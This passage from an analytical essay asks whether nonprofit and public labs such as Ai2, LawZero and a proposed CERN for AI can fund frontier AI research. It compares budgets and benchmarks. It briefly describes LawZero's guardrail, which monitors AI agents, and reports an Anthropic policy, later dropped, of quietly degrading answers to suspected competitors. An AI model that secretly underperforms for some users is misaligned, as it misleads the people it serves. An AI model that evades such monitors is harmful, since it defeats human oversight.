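Thinking Machines may be the first of these startups to learn whether investors will still fund them after the fall in AI shares. In September it was reportedly negotiating to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. FutureSearch had seen no report that the deal had closed. If it has not closed, the market may not be the reason, since the company's earlier talks failed while AI shares were still rising. SSI took money from Nvidia in July, before the fall, and has not yet had to ask investors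 for more in a worse market.

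## Nonprofit and publicly funded labs

Nonprofits have no shareholders and governments do not need dividends, so either could fund frontier research without requiring a product. The argument's second premise is that they cannot pay for enough compute. OpenAI's donors gave it $137 million in all before it turned to investors. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, spent more than that in 2024 alone and has never converted to a company, so it is a better test of what a lab can achieve with donations.

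### The Allen Institute for AI

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up Ai2 in 2014 and funded it until his death, when his estate took over. The institute's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, show that contributions supplied 99 percent of its revenue in 2024 and that its expenses rose from $43.6 million in 2021 to $145.4 million in 2024. That is growth of about half each year, which is fast for a charity. But costs at the frontier at least double every year, so Ai2 still fell further behind.

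Ai2's main language models are called Olmo. Most developers of open models publish only the finished weights, while Ai2 also publishes the training data, the code and the intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to

1,024 × 56 × 24 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million.

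The experiments cost much more. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million chip-hours for the whole Olmo 3 family, 82 percent of which went to trial runs, failed runs and comparisons between methods. At the same price, the total is about $16.7 million, or roughly a ninth of what Ai2 spent in 2024. Ai2 also generated training data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer.

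Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked first among the models tracked in Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Ai2 released an improved version, Olmo 3.1, within weeks. The table compares Olmo 3.1 with Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, and with two of the best closed models of the time.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) |
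|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 78.1% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 91.9% |

Ettinger and colleagues tested the first two models, and the other scores come from Google DeepMind, so small differences mean little. But the gap between Olmo and the closed models is large. Olmo got about five times as many of the science questions wrong as Gemini did. It still does well for its size, and Ai2 trained it on about a sixth as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen 3.

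Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training until he left Ai2 in 2026, gives a harsher assessment in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. He describes the models as obviously far from the frontier, even compared with others of their size. He says fully open post-training methods are about as far behind as they have ever been and are still falling further behind.

### Why its leaders went to Microsoft

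Ali Farhadi stepped down in March 2026 as chief executive of Ai2, one of the best-funded nonprofits in the field. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier, and that the board had to ask whether philanthropic money was best spent trying to keep up with companies that spend billions. Hilf in effect stated the second premise when he said it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit".

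Farhadi joined Microsoft's superintelligence team, along with Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and two other senior colleagues. Unnamed sources told GeekWire that Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, would now consider separate proposals instead of covering Ai2's general yearly costs. They expected the fund, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions, to prefer practical uses of AI to building general models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still working out its strategy.

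The researchers left even though Ai2 had funding for all of its 2026 programmes, probably because they did not expect it to let them build much larger models.

The fund's caution is understandable, since its entire $3.1 billion would pay for about six weeks of Anthropic's research compute at the rate estimated for the third quarter of 2026. If it gave away 5 percent a year, a common rate for foundations that want to last, it would have $155 million for all its causes, slightly more than Ai2 spent in 2024.

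Ai2 still builds language models, largely with a five-year grant of $152 million. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The grant pays for a new computing cluster near Austin, Texas, which Ai2 began using in May 2026. In the autumn, Ai2 released new software for training large mixture-of-experts models, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists a test system of 32 Nvidia chips. But most of the releases Ai2 announced between August and November concerned satellite data, climate, robots and tools for scientists.

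### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. According to The Decoder, he chose a nonprofit structure to protect its research from market and government pressure, and he doubted that companies such as OpenAI would keep to their original missions. Donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave nearly $30 million.

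LawZero wants to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions about the world but has no goals and takes no actions. One use would be as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability *p* that the action will cause harm, and block it if

*p* > *t*,

where *t* is the highest risk the operator will accept.

The team can test this idea without a frontier model. Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail* reports that the team planned to start with open-source models. But Bengio told the *Guardian* at the launch that a guardrail would have to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so a guardrail for the most capable agents would need a similarly capable model. He hoped that early results would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale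 of the best models.

A weak guardrail would be of little use. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of them harmful. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones, it makes about 10,000 mistakes, or a thousand for every harmful action, and most users would switch it off. To make far fewer mistakes, the guardrail has to understand what the agent is doing, which probably gets harder as agents improve.

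Bengio said at LawZero's launch that its first $30 million was enough for about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which would take it to roughly the end of 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest* that Bengio said in January his new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety by "a big margin". LawZero does not have to sell anything, but after a year and a half it has to convince its donors again, much as a startup has to convince investors. It will also need a far richer backer if Scientist AI works.

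### National research computers

Governments mostly spend their AI computing money on machines that many researchers share. In January 2023 a US task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would cost $2.6 billion over six years and give academics and students access to computers and data they could not otherwise afford. The NSF started a much smaller pilot a year later, partly with computing time that companies donated.

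Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. JUPITER, which opened in Germany that September, has about 24,000. The European Union and the German authorities are paying around €500 million for it, including six years of operation.

These machines are large enough to train a good model, but they also serve climate scientists, physicists and biologists, and an AI team normally gets only a share of one for a limited time. Nobody built them to train the best model in the world, so their size is evidence of what governments have wanted and only weak evidence of what they could afford.

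### Proposals for a CERN for AI

Some people want governments to jointly fund a frontier lab, as European countries have funded CERN since the 1950s. CERN has no product to sell. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, referred to it in 2024 when she proposed that Europe pool its resources for AI research.

In January 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a detailed plan with an estimated cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, several times CERN's own budget. The Commission's official scheme began that November with €107 million, about 1/300 of that estimate.

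CERN is also a misleading guide to how long the money would last. Physicists still use its main particle accelerator, which started up in 2008, whereas Morrison and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts four years. CERN's scientists had no rival with a much bigger accelerator. A CERN for AI would have to replace most of its machines every few years and buy more each time, or fall behind the companies.

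### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argued for another kind of shared lab in July 2026. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he says that a handful of companies now decide who can work at the frontier and which research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers to people who seemed to be using those answers to train a competitor. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make.

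He proposes a "research commons" in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computers, the best models and professional support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would contribute. He compares this to the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open so that anyone could build on them. He also thinks openness would make AI safer, because more people could look for mistakes.

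The comparison with the internet fits finished models better than the research behind them. Once someone has designed a protocol or trained a model, others can copy it for almost nothing. But the internet's protocols have changed slowly, while AI researchers need money to train a new, more expensive model every year.

Konwinski does not say what the commons would cost. He concedes that even a well-funded one would not match the budgets of the largest private labs, but he hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. He claims that a lab could do important work near the frontier with less money than the leaders have, so he does not really dispute the second premise.

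### The size of the gap

OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, mostly for compute. The table compares that one-year total with the budgets of the nonprofit and public projects. Euros are converted at $1.15 and pounds at $1.35, and the cost of Isambard-AI is spread over five years.

| Project | Budget | Amount per year | OpenAI's payments as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero, at its launch | $30 million for 18 months | $20 million | 860 |
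| NSF and Nvidia's grant to Ai2 | $152 million over five years | $30 million | 570 |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million to build | $61 million | 280 |
| JUPITER | €500 million over six years | $96 million | 180 |
| Ai2, all spending in 2024 | $145 million | $145 million | 120 |
| US National AI Research Resource, as proposed | $2.6 billion over six years | $433 million | 40 |
| CERN for AI, as proposed | €30–35 billion over three years | $12.5 billion | 1.4 |

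OpenAI therefore paid one supplier about 120 times what Ai2 spent on everything, including salaries. The ratio is still about 73 if we count only the payments OpenAI booked as research. No existing project comes within a factor of 100, and the one proposal that comes close has no funding on that scale. OpenAI also planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, four times the yearly cost of the proposed CERN for AI.

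Ai2 argues that its spending achieves more because other people can reuse its work. Its *Open by design* (2026) points out that most of the computing for a model can go on experiments, which a company keeps private but an open lab can share. If five labs wanted to train similar models and experiments made up 82 percent of the cost, sharing the experiments and paying separately for the final runs would cut their total spending to about a third. They would save less in practice because they would want to run different experiments. Even a threefold saving would leave Ai2 far short of the frontier, and OpenAI can also read Ai2's results.

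Private donors might one day be able to close the gap. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to charity were worth at least $112 billion when the company listed. That would cover Anthropic's research compute for about four years at the current rate, or a little over two if the cost tripled each year. But that fortune comes from a company that sells products, and there is no sign that the founders plan to spend it on a rival nonprofit lab.

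### Research that does not need the frontier

One reply to these figures is that a lab can do valuable research without the best model. AlphaFold needed perhaps $11 million of computing. Ai2's openness also allows some studies that nobody outside Google could do with Gemini. A researcher at Oxford, for example, used Olmo to study how the number of times a name appears in the training data affects which facts a model gets right. The study required access to the training data, which companies keep secret.

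Ai2's history only partly supports this reply. In 2024 its researchers improved a model from Meta using a method they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model earns a reward when a computer confirms that its answer is right. Similar training became central to reasoning models, but Lambert writes that Ai2 reacted too slowly when those models arrived, despite having done related work. Ai2 had also depended on Meta to give away the original model.

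A nonprofit can choose from a wide range of research topics, but the leading companies decide when it can start on some of the most urgent ones. These include dangers that appear only in the most capable models, which an outside lab can study only if a company gives the lab's researchers access or releases such a model.

### What governments have paid for before

Governments have also paid for projects of this size. The United States spent $25.8 billion on the Apollo programme between 1960 and 1973, or about $257 billion in 2020 prices. That averages $18 billion a year, slightly more than OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025. The second premise is therefore false if it is a claim about what a rich state could afford.

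Governments have generally chosen not to fund research on the scale a frontier lab needs. The whole NSF, which supports most fields of science, has a budget of about $9 billion a year. The United States funded Apollo so heavily because it wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and President Kennedy set a deadline of the end of the decade. A government that funded a frontier lab for the same reason would want it to win, so its researchers could face severe pressure over release timing even if the lab had no customers.

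Public funding on this scale can also end suddenly. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it.

### What donors and governments ask for

NSF presented its grant to Ai2 as part of the White House's plan for AI, which seeks American dominance in the technology, and named new materials and proteins among the first applications. Ai2 did not choose these subjects entirely by itself. The grant also arrived slowly. NSF announced it in August 2025, yet Ai2 spent only $2.33 million of federal money of any kind that year, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 407615* (2026).

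An agency's own budget can also be at risk. A few months before the NSF announced the grant, the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half. A lab that depended on that budget would have had to plan for a possible cut, however well its research was going.

Companies that give money to nonprofit labs have their own interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, has become one of the largest backers of American open-weight developers, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. In November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn one of Google's weather models into an open tool for studying climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model into a*). The tool will be free and Ai2 does not have to sell anything, but Google has paid only for that project.

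Private donors may also want visible results, as Musk did in OpenAI's early days. Peter Clark, Ai2's interim chief executive, said in a May 2026 interview with Ai2 that a nonprofit can work for a long time on problems that are not tied to short-term outcomes. If the Fund for Science and Technology starts judging Ai2's work proposal by proposal, Clark's researchers will have to persuade it that each of those problems justifies a long wait for results.
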